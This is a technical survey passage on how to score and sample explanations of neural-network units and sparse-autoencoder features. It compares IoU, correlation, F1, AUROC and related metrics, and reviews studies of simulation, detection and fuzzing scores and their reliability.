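Slides from 2026 by La Rosa and Gilpin add a figure of 26% for EfficientViT, a newer kind of image network. The gains in IoU are small, but the labels can be quite different. For one AlexNet unit, beam search returned "road and street and not white", while the best formula was "(waiting room or poolroom) and floor".

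Some of these errors affect how a formula uses its scene labels. For each of the three networks, La Rosa and Gilpin print both formulas for the first nine units on which the two searches disagree. Counting the scene labels in these 27 pairs of formulas gives the following result.

| Role of the scene label | Beam search | Optimal search |
|---|---|---|
| Covers whole images | 16 | 4 |
| Covers images except for some region, such as the sky | 7 | 3 |
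| Limits an object, part or colour to certain scenes | 4 | 15 |
| Excludes a scene | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 23 |

The optimal search mostly uses scene labels as conditions. One ResNet-18 unit's explanation changed from "(table and dining room) or lamp" to "(table or chair) and dining room". This is consistent with some units responding to a particular object in a particular scene. Harth's counts also need careful interpretation, because "floor and corridor" contains a scene label but marks only floors.

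But search errors can explain only part of the preference for scenes in ResNet-18. Beam search missed the best formula for 9% of ResNet-18's units, while changing the score, as Harth did, altered at least 54% of the formulas. The comparison is rough because the two experiments prepared the masks differently, but the gap is wide. A scene label that remains after an optimal search reflects the score and the vocabulary. So do the default labels that appear when a unit matches nothing well, which an optimal search would also return.

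An optimal search also cannot choose between formulas that mark the same pixels, because they have the same IoU. Beam search described one unit as "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset contains no such images, so this is untested. The optimal search returned "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit", which does not imply that exception. In ResNet-18, 17% of the disagreements between the two searches were of this kind.

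### What to report beside IoU

La Rosa and colleagues recommend judging a label by several scores, because each has a weakness when used alone. For labels located in the image, the explained and detected shares are the most useful scores to add.

In their work on open-vocabulary explanations, for example, La Rosa and Gilpin studied a network trained to recognise bird species. They took one set of labels from a segmentation model with a fixed list of everyday concepts, and the other from a model that accepts any list, to which they gave bird species, colours, shapes and parts. These are the averages for the strongest range of activations.

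| Source of the labels | Explained share | Detected share | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.029 |
| Open list | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.077 |

The fixed list produced labels such as "bird" and "animal". Most of the units' activity falls within the area these labels cover, but the units are active on only 3% of that area. Ranking by explained share would place these labels higher, although they reveal almost nothing about how the network tells one bird from another. When 100 people rated the two sets of labels from 1 to 5, they also scored the fixed list higher for alignment (3.83 against 3.32), but much lower for relevance to the task (2.59 against 4.30).

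Another test is to hide everything outside the labeled region and run the network again. La Rosa and colleagues call this label masking, and measure how similar the unit's activity is before and after. It could help distinguish a unit that responds to pillows from one that responds to pillows in bedrooms, since only the second should need the rest of the room. But hiding most of an image makes it unnatural, which may itself change the unit's activity. The test is also uninformative for scene labels, because they cover the whole image and nothing is hidden.

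When a vocabulary mixes scenes with located concepts, the simplest solution is to rank the two kinds separately and report the best label of each. "Bedroom" and "pillow" can both be correct for the same unit, and reporting both avoids choosing a value of *r*. IoU is a reasonable score for the located labels. A score that counts images suits the scene labels better, because the area of the unit's activity doesn't affect whether the unit picks out the right scenes.

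## Choosing a score for labels on whole images or tokens

When researchers label whole images or single tokens, each input has one number for the unit and one for the concept. For a unit in an image network, they usually use its average or maximum activity over all positions. The area of a concept no longer matters, so "bedroom" has no built-in advantage over "pillow". Prevalence still matters, because some concepts appear in half of all inputs and others in one in a thousand. Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well 18 scores work despite these differences in prevalence.

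### Two lists and a formula

The NeuronEval framework reduces an evaluation to two vectors of equal length. The activation vector gives the unit's activity on each input, and the concept vector gives the probability that the concept is present in that input. A score is any formula that turns the two vectors into one number. Within this framework, evaluations differ only in the formula, the source of the concept vector, the granularity (images, pixels or tokens) and the dataset.

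In some studies, raters look at a unit's top images and decide whether a label fits. The activation vector is 1 for the top images and 0 for the rest, and the concept vector is 1 wherever most raters agree with the label. The share of top images that fit the label is the explained share. It depends on the concept vector only at the top images, so the other images don't need labels, which is one reason this score is so common.

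| Evaluation | Source of the concept vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Raters judge a unit's top images | People | Explained share |
| Network Dissection | Annotated pixels | IoU |
| A language model reads the label and predicts the unit's activity on each token | The model's predictions | Correlation |
| An image generator draws the concept, and researchers compare the unit's activity on these and ordinary images | The generator's prompts | Inverse AUROC or mean activation difference |

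Mean activation difference is the unit's average activity on inputs with the concept minus its average activity on inputs without it.

A few evaluations don't fit the framework. Some compare a label's wording with a human-written description, which involves no activation vector. Others examine how a unit affects the network's output, but the framework covers only what activates the unit.

### Deleting and doubling labels

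In the "pet" example, "animal" scores well on explained share and "dog" scores well on detected share. Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests, which both start with a unit and its correct concept.

- In the missing-labels test, each input that has the concept loses its label with a probability of one half. The result stands for a label that is too narrow.
- In the extra-labels test, inputs without the concept gain the label at random, with the probability set so that the number of labelled inputs doubles on average. The result stands for a label that is too broad.

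They rescale each score to run from 0 to 1 and calculate the share of units for which it falls by more than 0.001. A score passes if this share is above 90% in both tests.

They ran the tests on eight groups of real units. Four came from the output layers of two image networks and two language models, two from hidden layers of image networks, and two from models trained to recognise attributes of birds, such as wing colour. They also simulated ideal units, which are active exactly where the concept is present, at five activation rates from about one half to one in 10,000. The table gives the share of cases in which the score fell, averaged over the groups for real units and over the rates for ideal units.

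| Score | Missing, real units | Missing, ideal units | Extra, real units | Extra, ideal units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| AUPRC | 96% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Explained share | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 100% | 54% | 60% |
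| AUROC | 95% | 100% | 59% | 60% |
| Detected share | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Inverse AUROC | 53% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 67% | 49% | 44% |

Only the top five scores pass both tests. Explained share, balanced accuracy and AUROC fail to penalize labels that are too broad, while detected share, inverse AUROC and mean activation difference fail to penalize labels that are too narrow. Accuracy and Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, fail both tests because they depend mostly on the many inputs where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent.

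The 46% for detected share is close to chance. Deleting labels at random leaves the detected share unchanged on average, so it falls for about half of the units. Scores with a 60% entry fell reliably at the three highest activation rates and hardly at all at the two lowest.

### Why rare concepts defeat balanced accuracy and AUROC

The failures are easy to derive for an ideal unit, which is active on exactly the images that contain its concept. Suppose 100 of a dataset's 100,000 images contain the concept. Every score for the unit starts at 1. In the extra-labels test, 100 more images then receive the label.

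- IoU falls to 100 / 200, or 0.5.
- Accuracy falls to 0.999, because only 100 of the 100,000 images are now wrong.
- Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on active and inactive images. All 100 active images are still right, and so are 99,800 of the 99,900 inactive ones, which gives about 0.9995.

The same steps work for any activation rate, *a*.

| Score | Fall with half the labels missing | Fall with twice the labels |
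|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Explained share | 0.5 | 0 |
| Detected share | 0 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | *a* / 2 | *a* |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.25 | *a* / (2(1 − *a*)) |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | *a* / (2(2 − *a*)) | 0.25 |

Doubling the labels lowers accuracy by only the activation rate, but it lowers IoU by 0.5 whatever that rate is. When the concept is rare, correlation falls from 1 to about 0.71 in either test, because it is then roughly the geometric mean of the two shares, and one of them has dropped to 0.5.

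Balanced accuracy and AUROC fail because they divide the number of false labels by the huge number of inactive inputs. Treating the concept as the truth moves the weakness to the other test. The airplane unit's balanced accuracy of 85.6%, for example, is calculated this way. If airplanes were rare among the test images, randomly deleting half of the airplane labels would barely change this score.

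Real units follow the same pattern. Each bird attribute appears in at least 5% of the bird images, while an ImageNet class appears in 0.1% of ImageNet images. Doubling the labels lowered AUROC for every unit in one of the bird models, but for only 30% of the output units in an ImageNet model.

The 0.001 cut-off is arbitrary, but the choice has limited effect. A smaller cut-off would let accuracy pass at the five rates tested, but accuracy would still fail on rarer units because its loss approaches zero as *a* does. F1, by contrast, loses a third at every rate. Changing how many labels were deleted or added didn't alter the overall pattern either.

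Combining two scores with opposite weaknesses can produce a score that passes both tests. F1 does this by combining explained share and detected share. The harmonic mean of balanced accuracy and inverse balanced accuracy also passes both tests, on ideal units and on the two groups of real units that Oikarinen and colleagues tried.

### When IoU stops noticing

The pass mark applies to averages, which obscure one poor result for IoU. For the 365 output units of a ResNet-18 trained on places, deleting half the labels lowered IoU in only 57% of cases, compared with 84% for AUPRC. Only correlation and cosine similarity stay above 90% in both tests for all eight groups.

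The two shares may explain why. IoU can't exceed the smaller share, and it nearly equals that share when the other is much larger. In that case, IoU also misses what the smaller share misses. Here are two invented cases in a dataset of 100,000 inputs.

| Case | IoU before | IoU after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active on 4 of the concept's 100 inputs and nowhere else; half the labels deleted | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
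| Unit active on all 10 of the concept's inputs and 990 others; labels doubled | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The "after" values are expected averages. In the first case, whether IoU falls depends on which labels happen to be removed, and it would drop by more than 0.001 about two times in three. A very strict activation threshold produces this case. This may have happened to the ResNet-18 units, since the team chose each score's threshold by its performance on a small set of other units.

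IoU therefore passes most reliably when the unit is active on about as many inputs as the label applies to. With a fixed threshold of 0.5%, many concepts are much more common or much rarer than the unit's activity, and correlation is the safer choice for them.

The results for the two hidden-layer groups are also somewhat biased towards IoU, because nobody knows the correct concepts for these units and Oikarinen and colleagues used the label with the highest IoU instead.

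### Random labels and real categories

In practice, a label that is too broad adds related images rather than random ones, as when a beagle unit is labeled "dog". To see whether this matters, the team repeated the tests with WordNet, a database that arranges words into categories and subcategories. They replaced each doubled label with the smallest category that contains the concept, and each halved label with the concept's largest subcategory. The units came from the output layer of ViT-B-16, an image network trained on ImageNet.

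| Score | Random half | Real subcategory | Random double | Real category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| IoU | 97% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Explained share | 96% | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| Detected share | 44% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 97% | 0% | 65% |
| AUROC | 99% | 97% | 17% | 52% |

They call the results essentially identical. The same scores do pass in both tests, but balanced accuracy and AUROC do much better with real categories than in the random test. A real category often contains many more than two classes, so it probably adds far more wrong labels.

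The check is limited by its choice of units. Training pushes an output unit for beagles not to respond to other dogs, so it responds to them nearly as little as to random images. But a hidden unit that responds to beagles may also respond to half of all foxhounds. Adding foxhounds to its label can then raise IoU, by the same marginal rule that allowed "table" to be added to "lamp".

### Ranking units whose concepts are known

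In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used only units with a known concept. With each metric, they scored every pairing of a unit with a concept, more than a million in all, and sorted the pairs by score. A perfect metric would put all the correct pairs at the top. They used AUPRC here to grade each metric's ranking, and random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.

The experiment has ten groups of units. The table gives the average and three of the groups: the 1,000 ImageNet classes, those classes plus 400 broader ones, and bird attributes that a simple classifier reads from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text.

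| Score | Average | ImageNet classes | With broader classes | Bird attributes in CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.468 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.407 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.298 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.279 |
| Detected share | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.859 | 0.210 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.798 | 0.999 | 0.746 | 0.319 |
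| AUROC | 0.765 | 0.997 | 0.714 | 0.203 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.695 | 0.999 | 0.187 | 0.243 |
| Explained share | 0.672 | 0.999 | 0.083 | 0.108 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.085 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.219 |

Almost any score works in a test on the ImageNet classes alone, because no class contains another. Once the vocabulary includes both "beagle" and "dog", explained share falls from 0.999 to 0.083. Every image that fits "beagle" also fits "dog", so a beagle unit's explained share is at least as high for "dog" as for the correct label. Mean activation difference has the opposite problem, because a unit for "dog" is about as active on beagles as on dogs in general.

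The experiment is stricter than labelling requires because it ranks all pairs in one list. A score can pick the right concept for every unit and still be penalised. Suppose one unit scores 0.6 with its correct concept and 0.3 with a wrong one, and a second unit scores 0.25 and 0.1. Both units get the right label, but the wrong pair at 0.3 ranks above the correct pair at 0.25. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether a value such as 0.3 means the same thing for different units. Methods that apply a single cut-off to all units, such as Network Dissection, need this property.

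Part of correlation's lead over IoU probably comes from using the unit's raw activity. IoU needs a threshold, and the team suggests that no single threshold suits every unit. AUPRC thresholds the unit's activity but keeps graded concept labels. It came first in all three groups where the labels were graded estimates from SigLIP, a model that judges how well a text fits an image. With yes/no labels, it was usually close to IoU. The experiment doesn't include correlation on thresholded activity, so its results don't separate the effect of the formula from that of the threshold.

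### Adding a constant breaks cosine similarity

Cosine similarity came second in the ranking and passed both tests, but a trivial change to the unit ruins it. Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the 112 units in one of the bird models. In the known-concept ranking, cosine similarity dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, and no other score changed. (The paper's text describes the drop as 99% to 1%, which doesn't match its tables.)

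The formula explains the drop. For a yes/no concept that is present in *m* inputs,

cosine similarity = √*m* × (average activity on those inputs) / (length of the activation vector).

The length of the activation vector is the same for every concept, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If the unit is inactive on most inputs, its average activity varies greatly between concepts and determines the ranking. Adding a large constant to the activations makes the averages similar for all concepts, so √*m* determines the ranking instead and the most common concept ranks first.

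In an invented dataset of 10,000 inputs, a unit's activity is 1 on the 100 inputs with its concept and 0 on the rest, so its cosine similarity with the concept is 1. Adding 1 to the unit's activity on every input lowers this similarity to 0.20, while an unrelated concept present in half of the inputs scores 0.70. Correlation is still 1 for the correct concept and 0 for the unrelated one, because correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting each vector's average.

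Adding a constant to a unit's activations does not change what the network can compute, because the next layer can cancel it by adjusting its own constants. A score that depends on this constant, as cosine similarity does, is measuring something irrelevant. Cosine similarity is less risky for units that are exactly zero on most inputs, but correlation avoids the problem and takes no more computation.

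### From correct labels to weak ones

Oikarinen and colleagues say that a reliable score must pass both tests, but that passing them does not guarantee reliability. Both tests start with a correct label and make it less accurate, whereas someone labelling a hidden unit usually has to choose among several poor labels. IoU passes both tests, yet it gave "grey" a higher score than "lamp" for a unit that neither label described.

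The known-concept ranking has a similar limit, because all ten groups consist of units trained or built to predict the concepts used as labels. Eight of the groups come from output layers, and the team warns that hidden units may be systematically different. The bird attributes in CLIP come closest to weak alignment, since even the best score reaches only 0.468 there. Correlation's lead over IoU, measured as a ratio, is also largest in that group. This is encouraging for correlation, but it is only one group of 112 units.

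The reasons for rejecting the failing scores are stronger than the reasons for using the passing ones. The failures follow from arithmetic that holds for any network, and a score that can't penalise a bad label relative to a perfect one is unlikely to do better when every label is poor.

### Cost and noise

Correlation needs a concept label for every input, including those that don't activate the unit. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Beyond Top Activations* that having people annotate 50,000 images for a single unit-label pair costs about $600.

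When a concept is rare, rater mistakes can bring the correlation and IoU of a perfect match close to zero. The study estimates that its raters were wrong 23% of the time. An earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), estimated 13%. Suppose a concept is present in 50 of 50,000 images, a unit is active on exactly those 50, and one rater judges each image. At a 23% error rate, the raters would find the concept in 38 or 39 of the 50 images and wrongly report it in about 11,500 others. The correlation would be 0.04 and the IoU 0.003, but the explained share would still be 0.77. Part of the appeal of explained share is therefore that rater mistakes lower it much less.

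*Beyond Top Activations* cut the cost to $2.16 per pair by showing raters the most informative images, correcting for that selection, and combining several ratings with a model's estimate of whether the concept is present. The team compared five labelling methods on 100 units from each of two image networks. The best average correlation was only about 0.2. Newer methods that use language models to describe a unit's strongest activations did no better than simpler ones, which the team attributes partly to overly specific labels. Linear Explanations scored highest and was the only method designed to explain the whole range of a unit's activity. Its win is less surprising than the low scores, because it comes from members of the same group and is designed for much the same target that the study measures.

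Scores also differ in how precisely a limited dataset can estimate them. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* gives upper limits on the error that depend on an effective sample size, which for some scores is much smaller than the dataset. The table applies the paper's formulas to an example with 50,000 inputs, where the unit is active on 5% of the inputs and the concept is present in 0.1%, mostly where the unit is active.

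| Score | Effective sample size | Largest error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50,000 | 0.006 |
| IoU | 2,505 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, with the concept as the truth | 50 | 0.19 |

Accuracy also converged fastest in the paper's simulations, but this helps little because good and bad labels for a rare concept have nearly the same accuracy. The limit for IoU is more worrying, since the true IoU in this example is only 0.018. Actual errors are usually smaller than these limits, but small differences in IoU between rare concepts may still be noise.

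### Practice since the tests

Some later work uses scores that pass. *LINE* (2026), a method for labelling units in image networks, and *NeuronScope* (2026), a method for neurons in language models, both report the correlation between a unit's activity and the activity a model predicts from the label.

Others still measure only one side. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a language model write ten sentences from a label and counts how many activate the feature to at least half its recorded maximum. This is a kind of detected share, so it favours narrow labels. If a feature responds to all dogs, the label "beagles" could score 100%.

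Any evaluation that relies on generated inputs starts with labels missing from its concept vector. Researchers know that the generated inputs contain the concept, but they usually treat all other inputs as lacking it, although some contain it. Scores that ignore missing labels work well here, but for the same reason they can't penalise a label for being too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest taking the detected share from generated inputs and the explained share from human raters, then combining the two into F1.

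*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests features without using labels. The researchers give a language model texts that activate a feature, have it write similar ones, and count how often the new texts also activate the feature. A low result suggests that the feature is unreliable, whereas a low detected share could also mean that the label is wrong.

Even a score that passes both tests can mislead if the activations can be predicted without the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a public collection of text snippets for testing labels of sparse autoencoder features. Most snippets are centred on the feature's strongest activation, so a rule that ignores the label and always predicts activity on the middle token reaches an average correlation of 0.73. On snippets cut at random positions, one model's predictions had an average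 correlation of 0.33 when it was given the real label and 0.01 when it was given another feature's label. Swapping labels in this way is an easy check on any score.

A feature can also match a label well because it encodes something that tends to occur with the labelled attribute. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched features to labelled attributes by F1, then tested the matches on pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a striped or a plain belly. A feature that encodes stripes should respond to the change. Matching scores and responses generally rose together, but larger autoencoders tended to match the labels better while responding less well to the changes. Larger autoencoders also have more features to choose from, which raises the best F1 by chance, so Klotz and colleagues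 subtract the F1 of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

For whole images and tokens, correlation on raw activity is the best-supported default for choosing a label, but it is less useful for diagnosing one. For a rare concept, a correlation of 0.2 could mean an explained share of 0.8 and a detected share of 0.05, or the reverse, so both shares are worth reporting with the correlation, along with the threshold used to compute them.

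## Choosing which inputs to score

A correlation of 0.8 between a unit and a label means little unless the reader knows which inputs were used to compute it. A person or a model has to judge whether the label fits each input, so researchers usually score only a sample. Most samples contain a much higher share of inputs that activate the unit than ordinary data does, because a unit that is active on one text in a thousand would be active on very few texts in a random sample. Changing the sample can move the correlation from 0.9 to 0.2, even with the same formula, unit and label.

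### Ten texts per neuron

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe the three-step procedure in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*.

1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the neuron's highest activations, and have it write a short explanation.
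2. Give only the explanation to a simulator, also GPT-4, which predicts the neuron's activation at each token of excerpts that the explainer has not seen.
3. Correlate the predictions with the real activations.

According to Huang and colleagues, step 3 uses ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, call this a "top-and-random" sample. They point out that it biases the score, and that researchers accept the bias because the method reduces variance with little compute.

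OpenAI published the study and released explanations for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI takes a score of 0.8 to mean that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is a weaker claim than saying it explains the neuron.

High scores from so few texts also tend to fall on a second test. Lee and colleagues picked neurons that had scored above 0.35 and had GPT-4 explain them again with the original prompt. The new explanations scored 0.23 on average. Some of the drop is probably due to their weaker simulator, but picking neurons by a noisy score would lower the second result anyway. Neurons picked at random averaged between 0.10 and 0.12.

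The bigger problem is that a label can be far too broad without losing any score. Suppose a concept is present in 0.1% of texts, and a label covers those texts plus another 0.1% on which the neuron is inactive. The top-activating texts are unlikely to include any of the additional ones. Even a sample of 25 random texts would include none of them about 39 times out of 40, and the broad label would then get the same score as the correct one. With five random texts, the scores would be the same about 199 times out of 200.

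Huang and colleagues make the same point with a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong, but it will get a perfect score unless one of the five random texts contains "2001".

### Testing the explanation's own examples

To find such errors, Huang and colleagues took test cases from the explanation. They sampled 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and built two sets of sentences for each. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the explanation covers and wrote a sentence with each one. For the second, the team searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fits the explanation. They used the first set to measure the detected share and the second to measure the explained share. Over 95% of the sentences were valid when the team checked them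 by hand.

The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another. Another, labelled as responding to reflexive pronouns, was active on "themselves" but not on "herself".

Across the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. This shows that a score of 0.95 is no more trustworthy than one of 0.8. The sample excluded every neuron scoring below 0.8, so the result doesn't show that the score is useless in general.

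The test is also stricter than the original claim in two ways. Any activation above zero counts as active, so weak activations matter as much as strong ones. Each phrase on GPT-3.5's list also counts equally, however rare it is in real text. A neuron that responds to the three most common colour words and ignores 17 rare ones would have a detected share of 0.15 on this test, but a much higher one on ordinary text.

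### Detection and fuzzing

In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI proposed two cheaper scores for sparse autoencoder features. Both turn the explanation into a yes/no classifier.

- In detection, a language model reads the explanation and several texts, then picks the texts that should activate the feature. EleutherAI used 50 active texts, five from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and 20 random inactive ones.
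- In fuzzing, every text activates the feature and has some tokens marked. The model decides whether the marks are on the right tokens. EleutherAI used 50 correctly marked texts and 20 with marks on random inactive tokens.

Paulo and colleagues later used, for each feature, 100 texts that activated it and 100 that did not. They estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70b costs $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, compared with at least $3,600 for simulation.

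Fuzzing provides little evidence about whether an explanation is too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it picks out the right token in every text of the fuzzing test because all the texts activate the feature. Detection could expose the error only if some of the texts that don't activate the feature contain "stop".

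Fuzzing still agreed best with human judgments. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 explanations fit particular texts, and the rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* also reports that fuzzing agrees better than detection with people's ability to spot a text that doesn't belong. Neither comparison had people look for texts that a label wrongly covers, so a broad label could do well in both.

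The choice of active texts also affects the score. Explanations written from a feature's top texts tend to be narrow and fail more often on weaker activations. Explanations written from the whole range cover more of the feature's activity but can be too vague to be useful. Paulo and colleagues point out that testing on top texts alone would not reveal that an explanation is too narrow, because the explainer and the scorer would both miss the weaker activations. Sampling test texts evenly from the activation range avoids this.

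### From a small sample to all text

In this invented case, a feature is active on 0.1% of texts. An explanation correctly flags 90% of the active texts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The table shows the explanation's expected results on four mixtures of texts. The last column gives the F1 of a useless explanation that flags every text.

| Active and inactive texts | Accuracy | Detected share | F1 | Correlation | F1 if everything is flagged |
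|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 20 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| 50 and 20 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| All text | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.002 |

On a sample of 5 active and 20 inactive texts, the explanation is right 96% of the time. But in a million texts, it flags 900 active ones and 19,980 inactive ones, so only 4% of the texts it flags are active.

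Correlation and F1 passed both label tests, but they can still score a broad label too highly here, because they penalise it only for the false flags in the sample, which leaves most of them out. A high F1 can also mean little, since flagging everything scores 0.83 in the second row.

Balanced accuracy is 0.94 in every row because it is the average of two accuracies, one measured on active texts and one on inactive texts. EleutherAI uses it for this reason. AUROC with the feature's activity as the truth is equally stable. Both scores are stable because they don't depend on how common inactive texts are. For the same reason, they don't reflect the number of false flags those texts produce, so they fail to penalise broad labels for rare units.

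If researchers know the activation rate, *a*, they can calculate the detected share on all text from a balanced sample:

detected share = *ah* / (*ah* + (1 − *a*)*f*),

where *h* is the share of active texts that the explanation flags and *f* is the share of inactive texts that it flags. The difficulty is estimating *f*. With *f* at 2%, a sample of 20 inactive texts contains no false flags about two times in three. Finding none is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any *f* up to 14%, and so with a detected share anywhere from 0.006 to 1.

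Even a much better explanation, with a detected share of 0.5, would wrongly flag only one in about 1,100 inactive texts. Measuring its detected share with random texts would take several thousand texts per feature.

### Texts that almost fit

Researchers can look for texts that don't activate the feature but that its explanation is likely to flag, instead of drawing thousands of random texts. EleutherAI tried taking them from texts that activate features with similar decoder directions (a feature's decoder direction is the direction it adds to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the layer's activity). It left these results in an appendix because the method did not fully account for similar features being active together.

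By late 2026, some studies report random and harder negatives separately. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* is one example.

For each feature, this November 2026 study uses up to 50 active texts from across the activation range, 50 random inactive texts, and up to 50 inactive texts on which a feature with a similar decoder direction is active. It reports one AUROC using the random inactive texts as negatives and another using the harder negatives, on which the similar feature is active. Two language models write the explanations, and each tests the other's.

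Suppose the 2% of inactive texts that the invented explanation wrongly flags all contain "stop" in some other context. The explanation's balanced accuracy is 0.94 with random negatives, but 0.45 with negatives that all contain "stop", because it gets every one of those wrong. Neither score is enough to calculate the detected share of 0.04, which also depends on how common the harder texts are. Harder negatives can therefore show whether a label is too broad, but not by how much.

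*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) is about explanations that fit several features equally well. It proposes discrimination scoring, which first finds the features whose activity has the highest IoU with that of the feature being scored. A judge then sees pairs of texts, one for the scored feature and one for a similar feature, and decides which text the explanation fits better. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the scored feature's text.

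IoU's ceiling also applies when it is used to find similar features. If one feature is active on every "stop" and another only on "don't stop", which is 20 times rarer, their IoU is at most 0.05. The broad feature may then not be among the narrow feature's nearest neighbours, although it would provide the most useful negatives. Ranking features by how much of the narrow feature's activity they cover would find it, but would also favour features that are active almost everywhere.

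The same paper offers a correction that takes less compute, which is to divide an explanation's detection score by the number of features that share the explanation. This is crude, since an explanation that is exactly right for one feature loses half its score if a second feature is mistakenly given the same explanation.

Other recent tests use very few inputs per feature. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a model reads an explanation and picks which of eight texts activate the feature. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which studies image features, a model predicts which of two images activates a feature more, with five pairs for each of 1,000 features. Random guessing would get all five pairs right for about 31 of the 1,000 features (1 in 32). Such tests can compare averages over many features, but they can't establish that a particular label is good.

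### A second draw of examples

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much scores change when researchers repeat an evaluation with different choices. They used autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and about 250 active features per experiment. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they tested purity, which measures whether a feature's strongest activations fall on texts that fit the explanation.

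The table gives the reliability of each score, which is the share of its variance that comes from stable differences between features. The team treats values of at least 0.75 as good and values below 0.5 as poor. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
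| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Changing the examples matters far more than rewording the explanation for every score except fuzzing, which is unreliable in both cases. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one draw of examples overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. The average over all features was much steadier. On Pythia, mean detection scores stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four corpora.

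Reliability can be low because the scores are noisy or because the features' explanations differ little in quality. If all the explanations were equally good, reliability would be near zero however precise the scores were. With either cause, the scores are a poor basis for picking out the best features.

Averaging over several draws helps if the reliability is above zero. By the standard formula for averaged measurements, raising the reliability of detection to 0.75 would take about 14 draws on Pythia, where it is now 0.18, and about 40 on Apertus. For simulation, the reliability estimates are slightly below zero, so by this formula no number of draws would be enough.

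The effect of changing the corpus is harder to interpret, because a feature for programming code may deserve a different score on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, both collections of general text.

The corpus also determines which features researchers can score. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in a large autoencoder for Gemma 2 9b were never active in 10 million tokens of web text. With text closer to the training data, 1% were inactive. Researchers who skip inactive features may therefore be averaging scores over a different set of features for each corpus.

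### Generated images and unlabelled dogs

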